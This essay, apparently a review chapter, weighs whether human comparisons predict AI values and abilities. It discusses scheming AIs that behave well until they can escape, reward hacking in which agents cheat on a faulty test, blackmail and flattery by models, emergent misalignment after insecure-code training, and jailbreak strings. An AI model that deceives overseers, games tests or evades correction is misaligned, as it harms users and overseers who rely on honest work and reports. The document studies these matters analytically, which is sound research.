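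Networks can represent the bad functions, but ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope show this with another experiment, in which researchers rewarded a network for failing on problems outside its training set. It learned the training examples almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones. In one such case, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples, even though networks with almost the same parameters scored below 53%, where guessing would score 50%.

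#### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of a network's parameters rather than functions. Training adjusts the parameters, and many settings can produce the same function. A simple function leaves more of the parameters free to take any value, so more settings produce it.

We can see the effect by treating a network as a computer program of 20,000 bits. Storing the answers to 992 addition problems takes about 14,000 bits, which leaves 6,000 bits free, so 2^6,000 programs contain the stored answers. If a general rule for adding takes 1,000 bits, that leaves 19,000 bits free, so 2^19,000 programs contain the rule, which is 2^13,000 times as many. From this count, we would expect the network to learn to add, and it did.

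This seems to save counting arguments in general, but it makes the one about goals depend on which goals are simple. One commenter argued that simplicity still favours schemers, because a very simple goal is unlikely to be the one we want, and an AI with almost any goal could do well in training by giving the right answers until it was safe to stop. Another replied that once we weight possibilities by simplicity, the number of bad goals no longer shows that an AI is likely to have one. We can infer that a given lottery ticket will probably lose from the fact that most tickets lose, but only because every ticket has the same chance.

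The second commenter mentioned an experiment with a video game in which an AI had to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right instead of getting the coin. When researchers moved the coin in a few percent of the training games, the AI learned to go after it. A huge number of strange strategies would also have fitted those games, but the AI learned none of them. The example supports both sides to some extent, because training first produced a goal that nobody wanted, but the goal was understandable and easy to correct.

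Belrose and Pope doubt that program length is very informative about real networks. They also mention evidence that training favours functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. That seems a better kind of evidence than either count, because it comes from studying how networks learn.

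#### What the addition example leaves open

Carlsmith replied that he preferred a looser version of the argument, and compared it to guessing where a man called Bob had dinner. If Bob's city has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, and we know nothing about his tastes, it is reasonable to take seriously the idea that he had Chinese food. If we then learn that he recently went golfing, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses, we know that counting can mislead us about Bob, but we still have no reason to be confident that he avoided Chinese food. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks that networks' success at addition isn't enough to dismiss scheming. He agrees that good evidence about what training favours would quickly outweigh the count, just as learning that Bob loves Mexican food would.

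The analogy is a fair reason not to rule out scheming. Belrose and Pope's estimate of 0.1% or less looks too confident if it rests on the failure of counting arguments, because a bad argument for scheming is not evidence that scheming won't happen.

The addition case also differs from scheming because a network that has only memorised answers fails on new problems, while a schemer would pass new tests for as long as it thought that failing would get it corrected. Another reader pointed out that researchers spent years developing methods that make networks work well on new examples, and that nobody has yet had the chance to develop methods against scheming.

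### The minds that people can build

Gyges compares the counting argument to a creationist argument about proteins. Most possible chains of amino acids do nothing useful, so the creationist concludes that a working protein could never have arisen by chance. But evolution makes new proteins by modifying existing ones. The proteins that let us see red and green, for example, are about 96% alike, so turning one into the other is much easier than finding either at random. Gyges argues that AI developers likewise start from existing systems and human data and change them step by step, so which minds they can reach matters more than how many are possible.

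The comparison with protein evolution is good, except that AI developers lack an equally reliable test of what matters. Natural selection keeps a changed protein only if the animal carrying it survives and reproduces. Developers have good tests of whether a new model can write software, but much weaker ones of whether it cares about anyone. Step-by-step change therefore keeps a model close to its predecessor but doesn't ensure that the changes are improvements.

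Pope made a more ambitious claim in 2023, when he objected to Yudkowsky's sphere. He thinks the minds we could soon build fill only a thin region of mind space, and that humans are spread widely through that region. If a long wire is coiled up in a room, it takes three numbers to locate a point in the room but only one to locate a point along the wire. Pope expects buildable minds to be like points on the wire, because few learning methods work well and most of the available data comes from people. He notes that human brains and the best AI systems both seem to learn mainly by predicting what comes next, with some learning from reward, even though most of the engineers weren't trying to copy the brain.

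#### Joining networks together

Pope offers two pieces of evidence. One is *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues, 2022). A network turns each word or picture into a list of numbers, which we can treat as a position in space. When the team trained the same network on the same handwritten digits several times, the positions differed each time, but the pattern they formed was almost the same apart from being rotated or flipped.

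They therefore described each item by the angles between it and a fixed set of reference items. For two lists of numbers a and b, the angle θ is given by

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which doesn't change if we rotate, flip or rescale the whole space. The team tried this on two sets of word representations that had come from different English texts. For the same word in both sets, the average similarity was about 0.01 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. After they redescribed about 20,000 words by their angles to 300 reference words, it rose to 0.86. They could also join the front part of one network to the back part of another and use the result without further training, provided that the back part had learned to work with these descriptions. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports such joins between networks with different designs and different training data.

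This is good evidence that networks with similar training organise information in similar ways. It is much weaker evidence about goals. A vet and a poacher may both know that a leopard is more like a lion than like a goat, but the vet wants to treat the leopard and the poacher wants to kill it. The networks were also all artificial, so the result doesn't show how close any of them is to a human brain.

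#### Forty directions

Pope's other evidence comes from *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True*, by Li, Tan and colleagues (2021). They trained a small image classifier with 78,330 parameters and saved the parameters after each of 30 passes through the data. They then calculated the 15 directions that best described how the parameters had moved. Each direction was a way of changing all the parameters together in fixed proportions. Next, they reset the network to its starting parameters and retrained it, changing the parameters only along those 15 directions. The retrained network classified 85.2% of new images correctly, compared with 83.8% after ordinary training.

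They report that 40 directions were enough for many standard networks. Pope's example is a classifier with nearly 30 million parameters for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. He infers that the minds this method could produce would vary in at most 40 ways.

But the researchers found their directions by first training the network normally. In earlier work that chose directions at random, the same classifier got only 58.4% of images right, even with 7,982 random directions. So the result shows that 40 directions can be enough for one training run once we know which ones to use. A different task might need a different 40, and the experiment doesn't show how many we would need to describe all the minds that people could build.

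A reader made the more basic objection that Yudkowsky's picture could hold even if minds vary in a small number of dimensions. Suppose there are only 40 dimensions, each with ten possible settings, and humans differ from one another in only 3. There would be 10^40 kinds of mind and only 1,000 kinds of human, so humans would still occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds.

Pope answered that the data a mind learns from matters most, and that its design matters much less. Training on human data has already produced a lot of human-like behaviour, so he thinks developers can get very close to human minds in the ways that matter for values without copying every quirk of the brain. He accepted that huge gaps remain between the text a language model learns from and whatever human brains learn to do well at.

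This answer seems to conflict with Pope's view that a clever snake raised among people would not end up with human values. The two may be compatible, because a language model learns by imitating what people write, while the snake would use what it learned from people to get whatever snakes find rewarding. If that is right, imitation may bring an AI close to us, and later training with rewards could move it away again. Pope's case would then be strongest for systems that get most of their training from human text.

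### Whether mind space is circular too

Forecasters who start from mind space also define their target by reference to humans, because the second premise of their argument is about goals that are good for people. They too can be charged with building humans into the answer. Critics can add that any creature's values are a small target in a space this large. Crows or intelligent squid could draw the same sphere of possible minds, mark their own values as a dot, and conclude that nearly all minds are monstrous. On this view, human values are not unusual in occupying so little of the space.

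A card game shows what is right and wrong with this. The chance of being dealt any particular hand of 13 cards is about 1 in 635 billion. The hand you get shouldn't surprise you, since every hand is that unlikely, but it should if it matches one you wrote down before the deal. Human values are like the hand written down beforehand, because people had them long before anyone built an AI, and nobody chose them to make the target look small. The squid's worry would be equally reasonable if squid were about to build an AI. Defining "friendly" by reference to humans therefore does no harm here, since the question is about humans.

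In the card comparison, the odds of 1 in 635 billion apply only if the shuffle is fair. If the dealer knows which hand you wrote down and is trying to give it to you, the odds depend on how good the dealer is at arranging cards. AI developers are also trying to hit their target, so its small size alone doesn't establish how likely they are to miss. The disagreement is about how skilled they are and whether they can tell when they have missed.

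The size of the target is also less certain than the picture suggests. In *Five theses*, MIRI compares getting values slightly wrong to misdialling one digit of a phone number, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar. This comparison may hold for an AI that will decide the whole future by itself, but it seems to fit less well for one that defers to people or leaves them alone, since many different goals would allow that. People also live alongside others with different values, though none of those others has had the power that Yudkowsky imagines for an AI.

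The claim that human values are complicated depends partly on the language we use to describe them. A program written from scratch would need an enormous number of bits to specify kindness. But an AI that has learned from human writing may already have a concept of kindness. If it does, a short instruction could refer to that concept, and the length of the program written from scratch would no longer measure how hard kindness is to specify. The instruction might still fail to make the AI kind, because an AI can understand a value without having it.

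It is also hard to define "mind" without referring to humans. In 2008, a reader asked Yudkowsky what he meant by the word, since he counted human brains as minds but not natural selection, which also finds solutions to problems. Yudkowsky had already noted the danger that someone might dismiss any system that behaves differently from us as not really a mind. But anyone defining the space of possible minds has to decide which systems to include, and the clearest examples to check that decision against are humans and other animals.

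## How human baselines have fared in predicting AI values

Human values could reach an AI through the text it learns from, the rewards it gets in training, or deliberate efforts by its developers to instill them, and these routes lead to different forecasts.

Language models first learn to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, a stage called pre-training. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, a model has to represent what each wants. If its values come mainly from this stage, it should resemble the people and characters in its text, even in ways that are useless to a machine. It should also be able to act like many different people, because the text includes characters as different as nurses and murderers.

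In post-training, developers reward the answers they prefer. If these rewards mostly determine an AI's values, it should come to value whatever regularly earned it reward. It would resemble people only where people learn from similar rewards in a similar way. A coding model that gets a reward whenever its program passes the tests might come to care about passing tests, even by cheating.

Developers also decide what sort of character they want. Anthropic's constitution describes how its Claude models should behave. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the same company, describes the constitution as partly an attempt to create a new type of AI character. If such attempts succeed, the AI should resemble the description more than it resembles people. It would probably be more patient and consistent than most people, because a company wants a reliable product.

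The influences of text and reward overlap, since developers use rewards to produce the character they want and describe that character in human language. If AI values come mostly from text, their resemblance to human values should last as long as developers train on human writing, but if they come mostly from rewards, the resemblance may fade as developers use rewards more.

### People as evidence about how values form

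Pope and another AI researcher, Alex Turner, think people are valuable evidence about how learning produces values, because people do end up with values and researchers can study the process that produces them. Most parents come to love their children, even though nobody's genes contain a description of those particular children. Genes seem to specify something much cruder, such as which sensations feel good, and people learn the rest. Turner and Pope infer that understanding how crude rewards lead to such values may help developers more than trying to specify exactly the right reward.

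One critic replied that evolution gave us empathy because it helped our ancestors, and that an AI will face no such pressure. That explains why evolution built a learning process that leads to empathy, but not how the process works. Similarly, the Wright brothers built a plane without having to evolve a bird, and engineers have used the same principles of flight to build machines that can lift a ton, which no bird can do.

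Another critic doubted that the process would still work in a very powerful AI. Healthy people have a selfish reason to support care for the sick, because they may fall ill themselves. An AI that expects never to be weak wouldn't have that reason. The critic also pointed out that people often treat animals badly. Supporters of Turner and Pope's approach pointed to parents, who care for children they could easily overpower, and to people who give up meat for the sake of animals. If researchers knew why some people come to care about animals and others don't, they might find a way to make an AI care in the same way.

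The variation among people is encouraging on this view. Picking the best of n people takes log₂ n bits of selection, so finding the kindest person in a thousand takes only

log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits.

Turner and Pope argue that human kindness can't be close to its limit if so little selection finds someone much kinder than average. This is a reasonable inference about people, but applying it to AI also requires that more of whatever makes those people kind would keep having the same effect in a different sort of mind. Turner and Pope have only partly explained how human values form, so for now their argument supports studying people more strongly than it supports a forecast about AI.

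### Kindness as an accident of history

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think human values depend on too many accidents to be a good guide to AI values. *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts with the example of wincing when someone else drops a rock on their toe. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that our ancestors needed to predict each other, and could use their own brains to do it because everyone's brains were much alike. On this account, evolution gave them a way to imagine being someone else and see what that person would think. The imagining wasn't fully separate from their own feelings, so they felt some of the other person's pain.

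An AI doesn't start with a human-like brain, so it can't use itself as a model for understanding people. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training, has to train it to understand people as something unlike itself. Yudkowsky and Soares compare expecting an AI to feel empathy with expecting a robot arm to contain blood, which human arms need only because of how evolution built them.

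Human values also depend on accidents of culture. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the Christian belief in the equality of souls helped to end slavery, and they aren't confident that people would have reached the same view another way. Raising an AI like a child wouldn't solve the problem, because culture shaped human values by acting on human brains.

Yudkowsky and Soares guess that empathy arose because our ancestors used themselves as a model of others, though they admit that the true story is probably more complicated. Even if they are right, language models may come to use one mechanism for both self and others in the opposite direction, starting with others. A language model learns to represent many people during pre-training, before it has a settled character, and Marks and colleagues report that it later uses many of the same internal representations to produce its own character. It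 doesn't follow that the AI will be kind, since the same mechanism can represent a torturer, and a good con artist can understand how a victim feels without caring.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the comparison with evolution that Yudkowsky and Soares make in the book. Like Pope, they think that training an AI is more like a person's learning than like evolution, and that its outcome is therefore far more predictable. For example, someone who grows up in a culture where everyone thinks charging interest is immoral will very probably think so too.

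Yudkowsky and Soares listed AI behaviours that they thought showed "alien drives", including blackmailing people, cheating on coding tasks, flattering users and making antisemitic remarks. Barnett and colleagues point out that people do all of these things, so the list fits a theory of "human drives" better.

They are right that the list is poor evidence of alien values, but it is poor evidence of human values too. People have done almost everything at some time, so a theory that AIs have human-like values fits almost any behaviour and can't predict which ones they will show. A commenter added that values needn't be alien to be dangerous, since a selfish person with superhuman abilities could also cause a disaster.

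Behaviour that no person would show is more informative. Researchers have found strings of near-gibberish that make a language model agree to harmful requests it would normally refuse, and nothing similar seems to work on people. Plenty of people already search for such inputs, so Barnett and colleagues seem optimistic when they reply that we have no reason to expect future systems to face inputs chosen to trip them up. Marks and colleagues suggest that the strings exploit faults in the network and so disrupt its performance of a character, rather than revealing what the character is like. If so, a human-like character can still fail in ways that we couldn't predict from experience with people.

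### The circle of human values

A better test starts from a specific fact about people that might not hold for AI. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. Benevolence (concern for people close to us) is next to universalism (concern for everyone) and opposite achievement. People who put unusual weight on one value tend to put less on those opposite it. Someone predicting AI values from human ones would expect the same pattern in AI.

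*Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) reports that when six language models, including GPT-4, were given ordinary prompts, their answers did not resemble those of a human population. When researchers told the models to answer as a person who emphasises a particular value, the answers showed the circular arrangement of values found in human populations.

Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, repeated this approach with seven models and more than five million questions. A typical prompt told the model to imagine being a person who greatly values power, and then gave it a standard questionnaire. The team calculated how strongly each pair of values went together, and turned the results into a map of ten points. They then moved, rotated and resized the map to fit the human one as closely as possible. The score was

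S = 1 − d,

where d measures the remaining mismatch, so that a perfect fit scores 1. Most scores were around 0.8. The fit was best when the simulated population included many answers from models that had no instruction about values, standing in for the roughly half of people who have no single dominant value.

The human baseline predicted well here, but training on human writing is enough to explain its success. The training data describes many ambitious and pious people, and probably Schwartz's theory too. The prompt supplies one value, and the model fills in the others that usually go with it. A novelist can do the same for characters whose values the novelist doesn't share. The result therefore shows that models can reproduce how human values fit together, but not that their own values fit together that way.

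*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) gets closer to a model's own values by comparing what happens inside the network when the model expresses a value unprompted and when it is told to. It separates what the two cases share from what differs between them. The shared part had a structure like Schwartz's circle of values, with two dimensions accounting for 72.5% of its variation, but the part that differed did not form a circle. So a model's own answers seem to draw partly on the knowledge of people it uses for role play, and partly on something the human pattern doesn't describe.

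Researchers can also derive a list of values from the models themselves. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies five: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Some are close to human values. Social responsibility, for instance, correlates at 0.645 with benevolence, and self-competence at 0.655 with achievement. But rationality's correlation with each of Schwartz's ten human values is below 0.5, so a researcher who used only his list would have had no good measure of it.

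### Where models stand when nobody assigns them a role

The match is much weaker when models rank values for themselves. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, had 35 people and 12 models sort the same 140 moral statements into nine columns by priority. Each column held a fixed number of statements, with eight in the top column and eight in the bottom, so the statements could not all be ranked as important. If models organised their priorities as people do, the two structures should have scored close to 1 on a scale where 0 is no match and 1 is a perfect match. The best result was 0.372 by one measure and 0.176 by another.

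These figures probably exaggerate the difference. The human structure came from differences between people, whereas each model's structure came from differences between its repeated answers, which may be little more than noise. Two models gave the same ranking every time, so they had no structure to measure. Zheng and colleagues also compared each model's average ranking with the main human viewpoints, which avoids this problem, but the best match was still only 0.332. When they rephrased the prompt for GPT-5.1, its new average ranking had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3 with the old one, which makes a low match with people hard to interpret.

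In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 questions to each of 106 models and placed the answers in the same ten-dimensional space as those of about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents. The models clustered at or beyond the edge of the human range, rather than being scattered among the respondents as would be expected if each model were like one more person.

The study gives a distance of 0.527 as a benchmark for how far apart people normally are. The leading closed models it lists averaged 0.984 from the human mean, and the open ones averaged 0.752. Most models were further from even their most similar country than any two countries are from each other. Nine of the twelve closed models were closest to a group that strongly values novelty, power and independence, which made up only about a tenth of the people surveyed.

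Zhang and colleagues also found that about half of the models listed varied less than the people of any one country. A single person answering repeatedly would also vary less than a country, so this result is not very surprising. The clustering is more surprising, because if text were the only influence, we might expect that models' values could fall almost anywhere that human writers' values do. Deliberate shaping would tend to produce a cluster, since companies want similar things from their products and reward an idealised version of human values. The text may contribute as well, because people often describe better values than they live by. Zhang and colleagues suspect that both the shaping and the text play a part.

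### Characters learned from text

Both results make more sense if a model learns many characters in pre-training, and post-training then selects one of them. Marks and colleagues defend this view, known as the persona selection model. If it is right, training an AI on an example of some behavior will make it more like the sort of character who would behave that way, so we should ask of each example what sort of character that is.

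In one set of experiments, researchers trained a model to put security flaws into code that users had asked for. The model then began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world, although its training had nothing to do with either. The effect went away when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between a child who learns to bully because bullying wins praise and a child who learns to act because playing a bully in the school play wins praise.

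Someone reasoning from human behaviour could have predicted this. We would expect a programmer who secretly sabotages clients to be untrustworthy in other ways, but not a teacher who writes faulty code for a lesson. The model follows the same pattern because it learned from human writing which traits go together. Researchers traced part of the mechanism in GPT-4o to an internal feature that became more active after this sort of training and strongly influenced the bad behaviour. The same feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text.

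But the results surprised researchers, and the explanation in terms of characters mostly came afterwards. It is easier to see why a human comparison fits a known result than to choose the right comparison before the result is known.

Some characters in human writing aren't human. When researchers made Claude Opus 4 begin its reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, it went on to say that the goal was making paperclips. Its training probably never rewarded that goal, but it is a common example in writing about dangerous AI. In another experiment, adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pre-training text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. So a better reference class for a language model may be "characters in its training text". Most of them are human, but the class also includes fictional robots and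 earlier chatbots, which may have a disproportionate influence on a system that knows it is an AI.

### Whether the resemblance survives more training by reward

If the resemblance comes from text, heavier post-training might reduce it. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, by Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), tests this with the records of 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments. The team compared base models, which have only been pre-trained, with their post-trained versions by measuring how much probability each model gave to the choices people had made.

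Post-training nearly always made models worse at predicting people. The average effects were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. But in the Qwen family, the gap between base and post-trained models grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people. These experiments cover psychology in general, so they don't directly show how post-training affects values.

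Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, studied choices that depend more on values. They tested how well 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predicted more than 10,000 human decisions in games such as bargaining and negotiation. In games with several rounds, base models beat their post-trained counterparts by almost ten to one. The post-trained models did better in single-round games, where people's choices tend to be closer to what textbooks recommend. People who play repeatedly start to return favours and punish slights, and post-training seems to make models worse at anticipating this.

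Training with reward doesn't always make models less like people. Binz and colleagues also tested a model after further training on human choices, and it had become better at predicting people in experiments it had never seen. Zhang and colleagues found that teaching models to follow instructions moved the values of Qwen models towards the human average and those of earlier Llama models away from it. The effect seems to depend at least as much on what developers reward as on how much they reward it.

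Much heavier training could produce skilled pursuit of a goal without any human character behind it, as it has in networks that learned to play chess and Go at superhuman level from reward alone, without seeing any human games. Marks and colleagues expect that scaling up post-training will create more opportunities for this in language models, and they think it most likely in work far removed from human writing, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor data. Post-training grew a lot during 2025, but their impression was that thinking in terms of characters remained just as useful.

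That impression could be right despite the growing gap that Binz and colleagues measured. An assistant can become less like the average person in an experiment while remaining a recognisable character, such as an unusually patient professional. In its announcement of the *persona selection model*, Anthropic even says that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default", and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant without it.

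One experiment suggests that post-training does more than choose a character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin. Heads meant that Claude would get a probability puzzle, and tails meant that it would have to help poison a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message rather than reply to it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, and the preference held across many versions of the test. The base model was split almost evenly between the two. The assistant's preferences had somehow affected text the assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues don't think this settles whether anything besides the character has goals, but results like this would become more common if they were wrong that characters explain most behaviour.

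### What models do

Most of these studies rely on models' self-reports, and people often fail to live up to the values they state. Yehudai and colleagues also measured behaviour, and found that its links to values resembled those in people, with an average correlation of about 0.6. But their measure of behaviour was also a questionnaire. A model gives up nothing by answering that it would donate to charity, so its answers may only reflect how generous people describe their own behaviour.

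Research on human conformity has found that people break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) therefore predicted that AI agents would too. In the experiment, agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. They could accept the failure, report the fault, or write code that cheated to pass, which their instructions forbade. Some agents could see a record in which the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

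| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

As predicted, the same cheat spread much more when the record showed that the system had accepted it than when it showed a rejection or no verdict. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

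The prediction based on people succeeded, but this is weaker evidence that the agents were conforming as people do. Most agents copied even a cheat that the record marked as rejected, so they may simply have learned from it how to pass a test that honest code couldn't. Post-training could also explain the effect of approval, since it teaches models to produce whatever evaluators accept. Vaid compared the agents with published findings about people, not with people doing the same task, so we don't know whether human programmers would have cheated as often.

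Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. Its makers presumably trained it on text similar to what the other models were trained on, which suggests that the difference came from post-training. People also differ in how easily they follow a crowd, but the human average would not have helped anyone predict which of these models would resist.

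### Selves that can be copied

Human concepts fit AI systems worst where they assume a human kind of life. We usually take for granted that a person has one body, one continuous stream of memories, and private thoughts. In work on AI identity, Kulveit and colleagues point out that none of this holds for a typical language model. Its operators can pause it, run thousands of copies at once, or return it to an earlier state, and its developers can inspect everything it computes.

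Forecasters often expect an AI to protect itself because people generally try to stay alive, but the AI could take "itself" to mean several things. If it identifies with its parameters, it might resist changes to them. If it identifies with its character, it might not mind losing the parameters but try to get examples of its conversations into the next model's training data. If it identifies with all its copies together, it might readily sacrifice one of them. An AI could also treat its replacement by a new version as death or as growing older. Kulveit and colleagues report that telling a model which of these identities to adopt can change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal.

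Even with a human's goals, an AI may need to behave differently. Suppose someone is trying to trick you into revealing a secret. You can refuse and say why, and you will be on your guard next time. If you were a chatbot, the other person could return the conversation to an earlier point and try again, having learned from your refusal, while you remembered nothing. Say that each attempt has a 2% chance of working. Over 100 attempts, the chance that at least one works is

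1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%,

even if the person learns nothing from the failures. An AI in this position would do better to follow fixed rules and explain less. A forecaster who saw it do so might conclude that it was more secretive than people are, when a person who had to live that way might do the same.

At present, models often fall back on human habits. Marks and colleagues mention that Claude has written of "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar, and that a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blazer. Someone who expected AI to talk like a person would have been right in these cases, because the models were copying people. Kulveit and colleagues think this human self-image is unstable because it stops making sense once the AI reasons carefully about its situation. They expect these inconsistencies to fade as models learn more from text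 about and by AI.

Kulveit also worries that human comparisons may be partly self-fulfilling, because later models learn from what people write about AI. A forecast that AI will fear being switched off could come true only because so many people made it. One commenter replied that some of this is unavoidable because AI systems have only human concepts with which to understand themselves. Another argued that human comparisons will fit better once AI systems have long-term memory, because a system whose decisions affect what it does months later is more like a continuing person.

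## How human baselines have fared in predicting AI abilities

Forecasts about abilities are easier to check than forecasts about values, because we can run a program to see whether it sorts a list correctly. Human baselines help with such forecasts only if a score means much the same thing for a model as for a person.

### When equal scores mean different things

Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. A test has it if it measures the same thing in the same way in two populations. For a single question we can write it as

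P(correct | θ, g) = P(correct | θ),

where θ is how much of the ability a test-taker has and g is the group the test-taker belongs to. Once we know the ability, learning the group shouldn't change our estimate of the chance of a correct answer. An arithmetic problem written in English breaks the condition for two equally good mathematicians if one of them reads only Korean. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, imagines giving a dog an intelligence test that works well for people. The dog would probably score nothing, partly because it can't read, although dogs clearly have some intelligence.

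When a dog scores zero, we suspect the test, but equal scores are easier to misread. If a person and an image classifier (a program that labels pictures) both answer "cat" when shown a photograph of a cat, they get the same mark. The person would probably also recognise the cat in a line drawing, or in the same photograph with a few pixels changed. According to *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025), such classifiers rely mostly on superficial features such as textures, and their accuracy collapses when someone alters the pictures in ways that people can't see. So a correct answer supports the prediction that the person will recognise cats in other pictures, but not that the classifier will.

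IQ tests, on which language models can score above the human average, raise the same problem. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow that skill at such puzzles may correlate with a wider set of abilities in people, but that would be a fact about humans. An employer who hires someone with a high score relies on that correlation, but nobody can rely on it for models until researchers have tested whether it holds for them too.

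### Two ways to misjudge a model

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two mistakes people make when they hold models to human standards. One is auxiliary oversight, which means concluding that a model lacks an ability when it failed because of some other demand of the test. A human example is a student who knows the material but fails the exam because they panic.

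Researchers can test a model's grammar by asking it which is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or by measuring which sentence it assigns a higher probability. Models often do better by the second method. The first method tests whether a model can judge grammar, which is a different skill from following it.

Unequal preparation can also make models look less capable than people. In one study, people beat language models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Similarly, a model that fails when it has to answer at once may succeed when it can write out its reasoning first.

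Someone could excuse every failure by blaming a side demand of the task. To check that explanation, researchers can remove the demand and test again. In one dispute, models did well on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (MNQ), but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders answered that the shuffled puzzles require counting along an unfamiliar alphabet, which language models do badly without a tool. If the defenders are right, a model that can run a program to do the counting should do well on the shuffled puzzles too. If it still fails, the critics have the better explanation.

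The other mistake is mechanistic chauvinism, or dismissing a model's success because people would reach the answer another way. A network might add numbers by a procedure that no person uses. If the procedure works on new numbers, Millière and Rathkopf count it as real competence at addition. A stored table of answers wouldn't qualify, because it fails on any sum that isn't in the table.

The image classifier falls between these cases, since it works on ordinary photographs but fails on doctored ones. Voudouris and colleagues interpret experiments on it by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues as showing a brittle imitation of human recognition, while Chilson and Schwitzgebel interpret the same experiments as showing a system that responds consistently to real features of the image that people can't detect. On either view, human eyesight is a poor guide to which pictures will fool the classifier.

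Psychologists who study animals have long had to avoid both underrating and overrating them. In one test, an experimenter puts a reward in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there, and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often fail to find the reward, and early researchers concluded that they can't keep track of hidden objects. Later work showed that the container distracts them, and several independent tests now suggest that they can keep track of hidden objects. People overrated the horse Clever Hans because he seemed to do arithmetic, but his owner was unconsciously giving him the answers.

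Voudouris and colleagues advise AI researchers to rule out alternative explanations in the same way, and to account for how the subject perceives the test. A language model processes a common number such as 100 as a single unit, not as three digits, which makes a sum like 100100100 + 999999 awkward. When researchers reduce this problem, models do much better. Millière and Rathkopf add that research presumably has to begin with human abilities, but should treat them as a guide to what to look for, not as a requirement.

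### Predicting success from human time

We can check whether a human scale predicts what a machine will do, even if nobody has settled exactly what the scale measures in a machine. Burden argues that the point of evaluating a system is to predict how it will perform later.

The best-known attempt is METR's time horizon, which rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

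1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task against the clock. METR averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean.
2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks, usually six times each, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.
4. The time at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's time horizon.

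The curve is a logistic one. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

A more capable agent has a higher α, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the human time doubles. At 50% success the log-odds are zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. With invented values of α = 4 and β = 0.5, it is 2⁸ = 256 minutes, or a little over four hours. The same curve reaches 80% at about 37 minutes, so an agent with a four-hour horizon would be reliable only on much shorter tasks. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

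#### How well human time predicts

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time-horizon measure, found that human time was "strongly predictive of model success". Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated how difficult each task was for AI from the pattern of successes and failures, and compared that with how long it took people. They considered human time a good predictor if it accounted for about half of the variation in difficulty, which it did for the software tasks overall.

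For tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the time a person needs has almost no relationship to how difficult the task is for AI. A rise in the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects more broadly that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, unlike the Celsius scale for temperature. If so, a time-horizon chart can show which system is ahead but not by how much.

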